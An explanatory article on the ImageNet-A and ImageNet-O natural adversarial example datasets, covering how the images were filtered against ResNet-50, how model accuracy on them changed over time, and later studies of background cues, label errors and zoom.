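# Natural adversarial examples: the ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O image datasets

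## What a natural adversarial example is and how ImageNet-A was selected

A natural adversarial example is a real, unmodified photograph selected because a given image-recognition model misclassifies it. Dan Hendrycks, Kevin Zhao, Steven Basart, Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song released two collections of such photographs with a preprint in 2019. ImageNet-A holds 7,500 pictures of familiar objects that models misclassify. ImageNet-O holds 2,000 pictures of things that fit none of the models' categories but that the models assign to one with high confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues revised the preprint in January 2020, and the final version, *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021), appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

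### Classifiers and ImageNet-1K

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list. ImageNet-1K, the dataset behind an annual recognition contest that began in 2010, has a list of 1,000 names. To build it, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines, paid crowd workers to confirm that each one showed the object in question, and gave every picture exactly one label (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Since 2012 the dataset has had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Its classes include everyday objects, vehicles and 120 breeds of dog. The labels are fairly accurate; the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors.

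Hendrycks and his co-authors filtered both of their datasets against ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network with 50 layers. It comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, who found a way to make very deep networks trainable. Each block of layers computes only a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on F(x) + x. At the end the network produces a raw score z for every class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

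$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the answer matches the label. He and colleagues measured a top-1 error of 22.85% for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet-1K validation images, or an accuracy of about 77%. They used ten-crop testing, a standard method that averages the network's probabilities over ten crops of each picture (the four corners, the centre, and the mirror image of each).

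### What the term covers

Most research on adversarial examples concerns images that someone has altered. The attacker starts with an image the classifier gets right and computes a tiny change to its pixels that makes the classifier give a wrong answer, although a person sees no difference. Basart's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), defines this formally. Let x be the original image, f the model and ε a change whose size may not exceed a small bound. Then x′ = x + ε is an adversarial example if the top class of f(x′) differs from the top class of f(x). The bound approximates the limit of what people can perceive.

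Keeping x′ close to a picture with a known label is also practical, because x′ can take that label without anyone looking at it.

A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that a model misclassifies, such as a photo of a dragonfly that the model labels as something else. It has no starting image and no perturbation bound ε. Because there is no original image to take the correct label from, a person has to confirm it. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) faced the same need in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, where they designed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. They required at least three human judges to agree, without dissent, on what each picture showed.

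Natural adversarial examples also differ from randomly corrupted images, which carry less information because a researcher has added noise or blur without regard to how any model will react. In a merely hard image, the object is tiny, half hidden or ambiguous, so people struggle to recognize it as well as models. ImageNet-A is supposed to contain only pictures that a person can recognize easily. Unlike "hard", the term "natural adversarial example" describes a picture in relation to a particular model, and another model may classify the same photograph easily.

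An unmodified photograph can count as adversarial under an influential definition from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018). In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they wrote that "what is important about an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it". How the adversary obtained it is secondary. They complained that work on defences had fixed on imperceptible changes, for which they could find no convincing real attack, and they pointed to a much cruder method, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until one fails. Any model with a test error above zero is vulnerable to it. Their example was a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. People with no evident expertise had fooled it with, among other things, a granola bar and a traffic cone, and Gilmer and colleagues remarked that one could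 imagine finding such pictures by mining the web for a model's errors. ImageNet-A did more or less that a year later, and the people who built it acted as the adversary by selecting the images.

The January 2020 revision of "Natural Adversarial Examples" argues that natural errors are a security risk because an attacker can reuse known ones without computing anything. How serious the risk is depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who wants to get any prohibited picture past a filter can use one already known to get through, but an attacker who needs to get a particular picture through still has to alter it. The argument also requires transfer, meaning that images selected to fool one model fool others too, since the attacker will rarely face the exact network used to select them.

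The 2021 text more often uses the term "adversarially filtered" images, which is more cautious because it describes the selection method and doesn't presuppose an attacker. Basart also calls them "hard-negative examples", a term borrowed from the older practice of collecting a detector's mistakes.

### Filtration and its precedents in language data

Adversarial filtration means running a fixed model on many candidate examples and discarding those it gets right. It is meant to guard against misleadingly high scores. A classifier may label a picture correctly because of a spurious cue, such as a background that usually appears with the class, and a test full of such pictures overstates what the model has learned. Filtration removes these pictures, but it also removes those the model got right for good reasons, because the filter checks only whether the answer is correct.

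The technique comes from research on language. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, built a test in which a model reads the start of a video caption and chooses among four endings. Earlier tests of this kind had made the answer guessable from style, such as sentence length. So the team had a language model write 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each caption. They then repeatedly split the data at random, trained simple classifiers on one part to tell real endings from fake ones by style alone, and replaced the easily spotted fakes in the other part with harder ones. The classifiers' accuracy fell from around 60% to near chance, while people still answered 88% of the final questions correctly.

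Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) studied a lighter procedure, AFLite, in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random portions of a dataset and records how often they predict each held-out item correctly. It then removes the most predictable items and repeats the process. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, this cut the training set from about 550,000 pairs to 182,000, and model accuracy dropped from 92% to 62%. They also applied AFLite to ImageNet, and the remaining pictures were visibly more varied.

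Hendrycks and colleagues say that the language researchers remove only the easiest items, while they themselves keep only the hardest. That description fits AFLite well, since it kept a third of SNLI. It fits *SWAG* less well, because the loop there cut the wrong endings for each caption from 1,023 to nine.

A second difference, which seems at least as important, is that ImageNet-A is only a test set. The filtering in *SWAG* and its successor *HellaSwag* (2019) aims to keep the dataset difficult however it is divided into training and test portions, so models can train on filtered examples before the test. Models tested on ImageNet-A train on ordinary ImageNet-1K pictures, without any of the filtered ones. A low score therefore reflects both the selection against ResNet-50 and any other differences between the new photographs and the training data.

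### The selection, step by step

ImageNet-A uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any mistake among them would be glaring. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals much more about a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. The selection also excludes rare classes (snow leopard), products whose look had changed since 2012 (iPod), vague classes (spiral), classes that tend to be in the background (valley), and classes that tend to appear together (bee and honeycomb).

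Next they downloaded many pictures for each class from Flickr, from iNaturalist (a website where users post and identify wildlife), and through the search engine DuckDuckGo. At this stage, the labels were whatever users had typed. ImageNet's own test images would not have been enough, because the filter would have removed all of them for some classes.

Two variants of ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet-1K, then filtered the images. The authors trained one further on the 200 classes alone. They left the other unchanged but used only its scores for those 200 classes. Both networks could therefore predict only the 200 classes, so neither could err by predicting a very similar class that the authors had excluded.

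Each of the two filtering networks classified ten crops of every picture, and the picture was removed if either network classified even one crop correctly. This is much stricter than ordinary ten-crop testing, which averages the predictions, so the other crops can easily outweigh a single correct one. A picture was also removed if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. That rule removes near misses, in which the correct class came a close second, and leaves errors that resemble those of a deliberate attack. The two filtering networks therefore fail on ImageNet-A by construction, and only the scores of models that had no part in the selection are informative.

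Some confusions, such as that between Persian cat and lynx, appeared repeatedly in the remaining images. The shortlist included each confusion at most 15 times so that it would cover many kinds of error. Graduate students then looked through the shortlist and picked pictures that were clear, correctly labelled and showed only one of the classes.

The figures for dragonflies, which came from iNaturalist, give an idea of the proportions.

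| Stage | Dragonfly images | Share of previous stage | Share of download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | 81,413 | – | 100% |
| Left after the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Shortlisted | 1,452 | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| Kept by hand | 80 | 5.5% | 0.1% |

About one downloaded picture in a thousand reached the dataset, but this is not the rate at which ResNet-50 fails on dragonflies. The 11% in the second row is closer to that rate, though two errors affect it. The ten-crop rule lowers the figure by discarding many pictures that the network would ordinarily get wrong, while users' mistaken identifications raise it because they survive the filter as false "errors". The last two rows mostly reflect the authors' wish for variety and how much manual inspection they were willing to do. Because ImageNet-A is a collection of failures, its numbers cannot be used to estimate how often a classifier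 fails on the photographs people normally take.

### How different the images are

To check whether their pictures come from a different distribution than ImageNet's, the authors used the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure that other researchers had devised for judging image generators. One feeds two sets of images through a network called Inception and records, for every image, the values in one of its late layers. Each set then becomes a cloud of points, which one summarises by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ (how the values spread and vary together). The distance compares the two summaries:

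$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance between two identical clouds of points is zero. "Natural Adversarial Examples" reports a distance of about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet.

The gap is large enough to show that the two distributions differ, but not why. New websites and a different mix of classes would both raise the figure. The filter would too, because Inception is also an ImageNet classifier, and images chosen because one such network misclassifies them are likely to be unusual inputs for another. Small samples also raise the measure, though hardly by this much with 7,500 images.

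A large gap in accuracy would matter less if the images were unreadable, so the researchers also estimated human accuracy on them, at about 90%. That figure is rough and comes from the same group that had picked the images for their clarity. Later researchers have tested people more carefully and found some wrong labels. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, people can easily recognize most of the images in ImageNet-A, and unclear photographs do not explain why a classifier would score in single digits.

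## How far accuracy fell and which changes to models helped

Ordinary classifiers usually label more than 90% of standard ImageNet pictures correctly in the 200 classes that ImageNet-A uses. On ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an accuracy of 2.16% for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network built differently from ResNet-50, and 2.17% for a newly trained ResNet-50. Random guessing among the 200 classes would score 0.5%.

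### Transfer to other networks

The original ResNet-50 scores 0.00% because the filter kept only pictures that it got wrong, so other networks have to be tested to show whether the pictures are hard for them too.

Other networks also misclassified most of the images that the original ResNet-50 got wrong. DenseNet-121 classified about one in fifty correctly, whereas it would have classified about nine in ten correctly if its mistakes had been unrelated to ResNet-50's. The new ResNet-50 had the same layers and training images as the original but started from different random weights, and it classified only about 160 of the 7,500 pictures correctly. Most of the failures therefore come from what such networks learn from ImageNet-1K rather than from chance differences between training runs.

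Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues list scores for 27 models in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, some weaker than ResNet-50 and some stronger. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, scores 1.77%, which is not very surprising because a weak network will often misclassify images that a good one gets wrong. ResNet-101 is better evidence, because it scores only 4.72% despite being deeper and more accurate than ResNet-50, the network used to filter the images. A ResNet-50 with an extra branch for estimating its own confidence scored 0.35%, which is below chance. The filter had also removed images that ResNet-50 nearly got right, so a similar network tends to rank the right answer low.

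### The 2021 experiments

For the final version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues tried changes to the training method, the training data and the network's design.

| Change | How it works | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (new ResNet-50) | Ordinary training on ImageNet-1K | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on images altered to fool the network | 1.68% |
| Style transfer | Repaints training images with the textures of artworks | 2.30% |
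| AugMix | Blends several distorted copies of an image | 3.8% |
| Cutout | Blanks out a random patch | 4.4% |
| MoEx | Swaps the mean and spread of internal features between images | 5.5% |
| Mixup | Blends two images and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels | 7.3% |
| Places365 pre-training | Trains first on photographs of scenes | 1.56% |
| Fine-tuning on ImageNet-A | Trains further on 80% of the dataset, tests on the rest | No clear gain |
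| ImageNet-21K pre-training | Trains first on about 21,000 classes | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 | Same design with 152 layers | 6.05% |
| Squeeze-and-Excitation | Reweights ResNet-50's feature channels using the whole image | 6.17% |
| Res2Net-50 | Handles several spatial scales within each block | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152 | The same, with more layers | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | A transformer, which relates every image patch to every other | 28.2% |

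Style transfer was meant to make networks rely less on texture and more on shape. It raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about ten pictures. CutMix did best among the augmentations, but the network still misclassified more than nine in ten pictures.

Fine-tuning on 80% of ImageNet-A helped little, although training on examples from the test distribution normally helps a good deal. That 80% is only 6,000 pictures, or about 30 per class, and the selection deliberately kept the errors varied. Learning to correct one error, such as labeling a dragonfly a skunk, therefore does little to help a network recognize other dragonflies.

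Adversarial training looked slightly better in the January 2020 revision, which used a different network, a ResNeXt-50 trained on the 200 classes alone. The method looks for the weights θ that keep the loss L (the penalty for wrong or hesitant answers) low even on the worst altered copy x′ of each image x with label y:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon} L(x',y;\theta)\right]$$

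Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to mislead it, raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 1.31% to 2.69%. A ten-step search chose the most misleading alterations, and no pixel value could change by more than ε, which varied up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Training with random noise instead reached 2.13%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on adversarial alterations. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89.22% to 81.88%. The small gain does not justify that loss, as the authors also noted. Training only on stylised images did worse, with 2.09% on ImageNet-A and 65.87% on ordinary pictures.

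### Is architecture the promising path?

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded in 2021 that augmentation hardly helps, that extra public data helps to a limited extent, and that better architectures are the promising path. The largest numbers in the table are for models with different architectures, but those models differ from ResNet-50 in other ways too, so the results don't isolate the effect of architecture.

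The tiny, small and base versions of DeiT, a transformer, score 7.25%, 19.1% and 28.2%, so accuracy rises with size. DeiT-small is the fairest comparison with ResNet-50 because it has roughly as many parameters, and it scores some 17 points higher. DeiT's developers also trained it with Mixup, which on its own tripled ResNet-50's score. Mixup alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the experiment can't show how much of it comes from the transformer and how much from the way it was trained.

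A later result suggests that using a transformer is not enough to do well on ImageNet-A. *DINOv2* (2023) compares several networks by linear probing, in which a trained network is frozen and only a final linear layer is fitted to ImageNet-1K. A very large transformer trained on ImageNet-1K with MAE, a method in which the network fills in hidden parts of images, scored 10.2% on ImageNet-A. That is far below DeiT-base, although the MAE network is much bigger and learned from the same images. The comparison is rough because MAE was not designed for frozen use.

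There is also a simpler explanation for many of the gains, which is that the better architectures are better at ordinary ImageNet as well. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, set out to separate the two on 204 models. They gave the example of one model that drops from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the shifted test, but it lost 14 points where the first lost five. Their measure, effective robustness, is

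$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from the standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated it by fitting a line, on suitably stretched axes, through models trained on ImageNet-1K without any special attempt at robustness. A model on that line has ρ = 0 however high its raw score.

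In the study's tests, changing the architecture improved robustness little beyond what higher standard accuracy predicted. Training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural distribution shifts, but it did not help consistently. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points lower than its standard accuracy predicted on ImageNetV2, a newly collected imitation of the ImageNet test set. These results are evidence against the 2021 conclusion, though the study came out before DeiT and so could not test it.

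### The knee

Taori and colleagues found that ImageNet-A differed from the other natural shifts they studied. When they plotted ImageNet-A accuracy against ordinary accuracy on the same classes, the points formed a "knee" at ResNet-50. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored near chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

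Some of the gains from architectural changes may reflect better ordinary accuracy more than greater robustness. In the 2020 revision, adding Squeeze-and-Excitation to a ResNeXt-101 raised ImageNet-A accuracy by about ten points and ordinary accuracy by less than one. At a rate of eight or more ImageNet-A points per point of ordinary accuracy, that small improvement could account for most of the gain.

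Taori and colleagues inferred that adversarial filtering can produce a test that is hard only for a particular class of existing models, and not necessarily a harder distribution shift. They pointed to *SWAG*, a filtered language test. When it was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%, but two months later the language model BERT scored 86%. By contrast, the initial drop in accuracy was small on ImageNetV2, which was not filtered against a model, but progress in closing it was slow. One of the strongest models in the study, trained with 300 million extra images by a method called Noisy Student, reduced the drop only from 8.6 points to 7.5.

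ImageNet-A accuracy rose more steeply than ordinary accuracy partly because it had more room to rise. Ordinary accuracy on the 200 classes was already above 90%, leaving fewer than ten points to gain, while nearly 98 remained on ImageNet-A. A series of models that approached 100% on both would have to gain about ten times as many points on ImageNet-A.

Another defense of ImageNet-A is that models took much longer to do well on it than on *SWAG*, which took them two months. Google's CoCa reached 90% on ImageNet-A in 2022, three years after the dataset's release, and it had learned from billions of captioned images. The techniques available in 2019 and 2020 did not reach that accuracy. People could recognize what was in most of the pictures, so the models' errors were real, and networks in wide use at the time shared them.

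Both sides seem right about different things. The pictures usefully exposed a weakness common to a generation of networks. But a score of 2% exaggerated how badly those networks handled difficult photographs in general, because the selection had removed the ones ResNet-50 could handle. One would expect such a selection to produce the knee.

### Scores since 2021

Most of the later progress came from models trained on pictures and their captions from the web, using a method that OpenAI introduced with CLIP in 2021. One network turns images into vectors, another turns text into vectors, and training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. The model then classifies a picture by choosing the class name whose vector is nearest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no training on ImageNet's labelled pictures.

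*Perception Encoder* (2025) gives zero-shot scores for many such models, including its own PEcore family:

| Model | Parameters in the image network | Input width (pixels) | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP-L | 0.3 billion | 384 | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| SigLIP 2-L | 0.3 billion | 384 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| EVA-18B | 17.5 billion | 224 | 83.8% | 87.3% |
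| EVA-18B | 17.5 billion | 336 | 83.9% | 88.9% |
| PEcore L | 0.3 billion | 336 | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| CoCa | 1.0 billion | 576 | 86.3% | 90.2% |
| SigLIP 2-g | 1.1 billion | 384 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PEcore G | 1.9 billion | 448 | 85.4% | 92.6% |

In the first row, SigLIP-B does about as well on ordinary ImageNet pictures as ResNet-50, which gets about 77%, yet it scores 45.1% on ImageNet-A against ResNet-50's 2.17%. Ordinary accuracy therefore cannot explain the gap. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ResNet-50 because the filter targeted that design, but even DeiT-base, the best of the 2021 networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone, reached only 28.2%.

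The highest accuracy in the table, 92.6%, is above the rough human estimate of 90%, and wrong labels put some limit on what any model can score. ImageNet-A therefore has little room left to separate the best models.

Scores from linear probing are lower. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 89.0% for PEcore G, 84.6% for SigLIP 2-g, and 86.9% for its own model, which learned from images without captions. *Xray-Visual Models* (February 2026), from Meta, reports 88.9% for a model trained on social-media pictures.

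PEcore G scores 85.4% on ImageNet-1K zero-shot and 89.3% with a final layer fitted to ImageNet-1K's training pictures, but its ImageNet-A score drops from 92.6% to 89.0%. SigLIP 2-g's ImageNet-A score drops by about six points. The new layer may pick up spurious cues that hold in ImageNet-1K and fail in ImageNet-A. However, the two evaluations may also differ in other details, which can affect scores a great deal. One of the Xray models scores 86.3% on ImageNet-A in a standard zero-shot test and 65.2% in MMEB, a benchmark for models that turn images and text into vectors, although it scores 83.3% on ImageNet-1K both times.

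MMEB also has results for some multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Small models built on Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and adapted to produce vectors score between 28.8% and 50.9% on ImageNet-A. These models have about two billion parameters and were scored on the harder test, so their results don't show how well large chat models would do.

### Training data, size and resolution

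More varied training data appears to help most, though few comparisons isolate its effect. In the linear-probing results of *DINOv2*, the MAE model trained on ImageNet-1K scored 10.2%, a large transformer trained on ImageNet-22K (about 22,000 classes) scored 41.5%, and a larger one trained on two billion captioned web images scored 63.8%. These models also differed in training method and size. Size alone does not explain the order, because DINOv2's smallest model, trained on 142 million images, scored 33.5%, well above the far bigger MAE model.

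*Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) describes Proteus, a set of student networks trained to imitate DINOv2 networks using only ImageNet-1K's 1.2 million pictures. The large student scored 68.7% on ImageNet-A, against 71.4% for the DINOv2 network of the same size. A network can therefore get most of the teacher's accuracy on ImageNet-A from ImageNet-1K's photographs if a good teacher supplies the targets in place of the usual labels, though the teacher itself had to learn from a larger dataset. The students trailed by about three points at every size, even where they did better on ordinary pictures, and the researchers suspected that the cause was a lack of training data.

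The effect of resolution is easier to see. Increasing the input width from 224 to 336 pixels raises EVA-18B's accuracy by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A but only 0.1 on ImageNet-1K. *Perception Encoder* similarly found that adding a final training stage at 336 pixels, with total computation held fixed, raised accuracy by 0.5 points on ImageNet-1K and by an average of 1.4 points across six tests, including ImageNet-A. Higher resolution gives small objects more pixels, which may matter less for ordinary ImageNet pictures because they tend to show their object large.

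Training technique also affects accuracy. SigLIP 2-L scores nearly eight points higher than SigLIP-L, although the two have the same size, resolution and number of training images. PEcore L, which was trained partly to imitate PEcore G, scores slightly higher than an EVA model with more than 50 times as many parameters.

### Test images in the training data

ImageNet-A's pictures came from public websites, and the later models were trained on billions of images gathered from the web, so some of the test pictures may well have been in their training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that 4.64% of ImageNet's own test images had exact or near-exact copies in LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images. The study did not cover ImageNet-A.

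Leakage on that scale could not explain the rise from 2% to 90%. If 5% of ImageNet-A had leaked and a model had memorised every leaked picture, its score would go up by at most five points. That is enough to change the ranking at the top of the table, where one or two points separate neighbouring models.

Pictures that merely resemble the test images could do more. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, investigated this by retraining CLIP. They first confirmed that similarity matters: CLIP correctly classified 35% of test sketches that had no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69% of those with duplicates there. Then, for each test image t, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet-1K's training set and removed from LAION every image x that was closer still:

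$$s(t,x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet-1K}} s(t,x')$$

Here s measures how nearly the vectors of two images point in the same direction. After this pruning, LAION was no closer to the test images than ImageNet-1K. CLIP lost some accuracy on certain benchmarks, but its overall performance stayed high. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches cannot fully explain CLIP's performance and that some other property of the web data, which they did not identify, must contribute.

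## Which misleading cues the images contain

Hendrycks and colleagues use photographs of cows to explain the spurious cues that filtration is meant to guard against. Cows in photographs usually stand on green pasture, so a classifier trained on such photographs can score well by recognising the grass rather than the cow.

### The failures the authors saw

Many of the errors that "Natural Adversarial Examples" describes involve things that often appear near an object. Networks trained on ImageNet-1K associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, wood with nails, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys. The training labels encourage this because each one applies to a whole picture and doesn't mark where the object is.

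Colour and texture also mislead networks. One network labelled a black and white dragonfly a skunk. Another picture was labelled "banana" with high confidence, but was labelled correctly after researchers changed its colours.

Networks also assign a class to things that share only a rough shape or a single part with its members. They label shadows as sundials, confuse tricycles with bicycles and circles, and confuse digital clocks with keyboards and calculators. One network labeled a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face.

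Some predictions vary erratically with small changes in the scene. Across frames of a swimming alligator, the predictions included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

The authors drew up this list after looking at tens of thousands of candidate pictures, and they used heatmaps to see which regions had influenced the networks. A common heatmap method, Grad-CAM, works on the feature maps A in a late layer of the network. For a class c it computes

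$$L^c = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

where the weight α is the average gradient of the class's score with respect to feature map k. Bright regions are those that pushed the score up. The map does not reveal what the network would have answered without them, so it suggests a cause but doesn't prove one. Looking only at failures has a similar weakness, since snow also appears in many pictures that no network calls a shovel. The recoloured banana is better evidence because the authors changed one thing and the answer changed with it, but it is a single picture.

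### What filtration does to the cues

The 2021 version of "Natural Adversarial Examples" claims that adversarial filtration yields images with "limited spurious cues". Suppose that "cow" were one of the classes. ResNet-50 would label most cows on pasture correctly, and the filter would discard those pictures. It would keep a larger share of the pictures that show cows elsewhere. The claim is right in the sense that cues that help ResNet-50 should be scarce in ImageNet-A.

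A network can easily misclassify an image that contains a cue for another class. For example, a photo of a cow in front of a snowbank passes the filter if the snow makes the network answer "shovel". Filtration can therefore remove images with helpful cues while increasing the share with misleading ones.

A low score means different things depending on whether the remaining backgrounds are merely unhelpful or misleading. If they are merely unhelpful, the networks fail because they cannot recognise the object, and removing the background should change accuracy little. If they are misleading, removing them should raise accuracy considerably, and heatmaps for the wrong answers should often highlight areas outside the object. In that case, a network that had learned different associations from other training data should also do better on the same images.

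### Cropping away the background

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, tested the role of the background. They had noticed that ImageNet-A's backgrounds were larger and more cluttered than ImageNet's, and often unusual. Some stingrays, for example, lay on the shore.

One study drew 100 ImageNet-A pictures at random and made Grad-CAM heatmaps for a ResNeXt-50, which got 6% of them right. In about 70% of the misclassified pictures, the heatmap for the wrong answer missed the object entirely. In one of these, the surroundings of a stingray led the network to answer "volcano" with 88% confidence.

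This fits the idea of misleading backgrounds, but less strongly than it seems to. A stingray does not look much like a volcano, so the features that led the network to predict a volcano would tend to lie elsewhere in the picture. The researchers also judged the overlap by eye. Heatmaps for the correct class often overlapped the object, which suggests that the network detected some evidence for the right answer but that other evidence outweighed it.

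In their larger experiments, Li and colleagues used object detectors, which propose boxes that may contain an object and then classify the contents of each. They built a detector called Faster R-CNN around an ordinary classifier, known as its backbone, and trained it on ImageNet pictures that came with boxes. They took the class of the box with the highest confidence score as the answer. Separately, ten volunteers drew a rectangle around the object in each ImageNet-A picture, and the researchers gave the classifiers only the contents of the rectangle.

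| Network | Whole picture | Inside a detector | Hand-cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| ResNeXt-101 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 14.17% | 22.17% | 38.03% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 45.74% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training | 44.7% | 53.95% | 59.63% |

Every detector beat its own backbone. Higher input resolution explains little of this, since ResNeXt-101 reached only 7.43% on whole pictures at the detector's resolution. But the detectors had an advantage in training, because boxes marked the object in each picture.

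Cropping removes the background, but stretching the crop to the network's input size also enlarges the object. To separate the two effects for ResNet-50, Li and colleagues grouped the crops by size and gave each group to the network at the closest input size it could accept. For example, an object of 107 by 73 pixels in the standard 224-pixel picture went in at 112 by 112. Accuracy rose from 0% to 16.94% with objects at roughly their original size, and to 25.17% when every crop was enlarged to 224 by 224. By these figures, removing the background accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

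That split is unreliable because ResNet-50 started at 0% accuracy. The filter had removed every picture it got right, so almost any change to the remaining ones can correct some answers without spoiling any. In 2,140 of the pictures, the object already spanned more than half the frame, so cropping changed comparatively little, yet ResNet-50 still went from 0% to 11.92% on them. The filter had also removed pictures that ResNet-50 nearly got right, which limits the effect of the selection, but these numbers don't show how much of the 16.94% that effect explains.

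EfficientNet-B7 offers a fairer test, because the researchers did not use it to select the images and cropping could lower its accuracy as well as raise it. Cropping raised its accuracy by 11 points, even though the researchers fed in the crops at 400 pixels instead of 600 to offset the enlargement. Backgrounds therefore cause some of the failures, as one would expect if the filter concentrates misleading cues, but not all of them, since EfficientNet-B7 still misclassified half of the cropped images.

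### Wrong labels and human accuracy

Li and colleagues removed 127 pictures, or 1.7% of ImageNet-A, while preparing the crops. Some had wrong labels. One picture labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and another labelled "pretzel" showed only other food. Others showed several classes at once, such as a pug with a basketball or a lynx with chairs, although the original selection was meant to exclude these. More labels may be wrong, because the volunteers were there to draw boxes and could easily have missed an animal labelled as the wrong species. Errors at this rate cannot explain single-digit accuracy, but they matter when comparing models that score above 90%.

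The researchers then built ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 pictures, to test recognition with less interference from the background. They removed pictures with very small objects and those whose crops ResNet-50 could recognise, then cropped the rest until the object filled about as much of the frame as is usual for its class in ImageNet. ResNet-50 still mistook a chameleon for a lynx, a red fox for a flamingo, and a butterfly under gauze for an apron. Unusual shapes and textures can evidently mislead a network even when the background has little influence.

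The researchers trained two people on 600 ImageNet pictures, then tested them on a random sample of 600 from ImageNet-A-Plus. The two people identified 79.5% and 76.7% of the sample, while the best network scored 49.57% on the full set. At least one of them was right on 92% of the sample, and the pictures that neither recognised tended to be harder for the networks too. Both people scored below the original authors' estimate of about 90% for ImageNet-A, although the results are not directly comparable because ImageNet-A-Plus is a subset that had passed a second filter. The individual scores still suggest that a single person would not find all of these pictures easy.

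### The power of zoom

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied how much a network's accuracy depends on the framing of a picture. They resized each picture to 36 scales, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels, and at each scale cut out a 224-pixel square around each of nine points on a grid. This made 324 versions of every picture, some zoomed in and some zoomed out. They counted a picture as solved if a network labelled at least one version correctly, and repeated the count with the 36 most useful zooms.

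| ImageNet-A accuracy | Standard crop | Best of 36 zooms | Best of 324 zooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 55.68% | 66.68% |
| ViT-B/32, a transformer trained on ImageNet | 9.64% | 68.43% | 78.03% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.28% | 97.16% | 98.45% |
| Guessing a different class each time | 0.5% | 18% | 100% |

The zoom results are upper bounds, because only someone who knows the right answer can pick the zoom that produces it. In actual use, a classifier would produce 324 possibly conflicting answers, with no way to tell which was correct.

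The number of attempts also inflates the scores. With 324 guesses, someone could name all 200 classes. Even random guesses with repeats would include the right class about 80% of the time, more often than ResNet-50's answers did. The results for 36 zooms are far above the 18% expected from guessing, so they are more informative, although the researchers chose those zooms because they had worked well.

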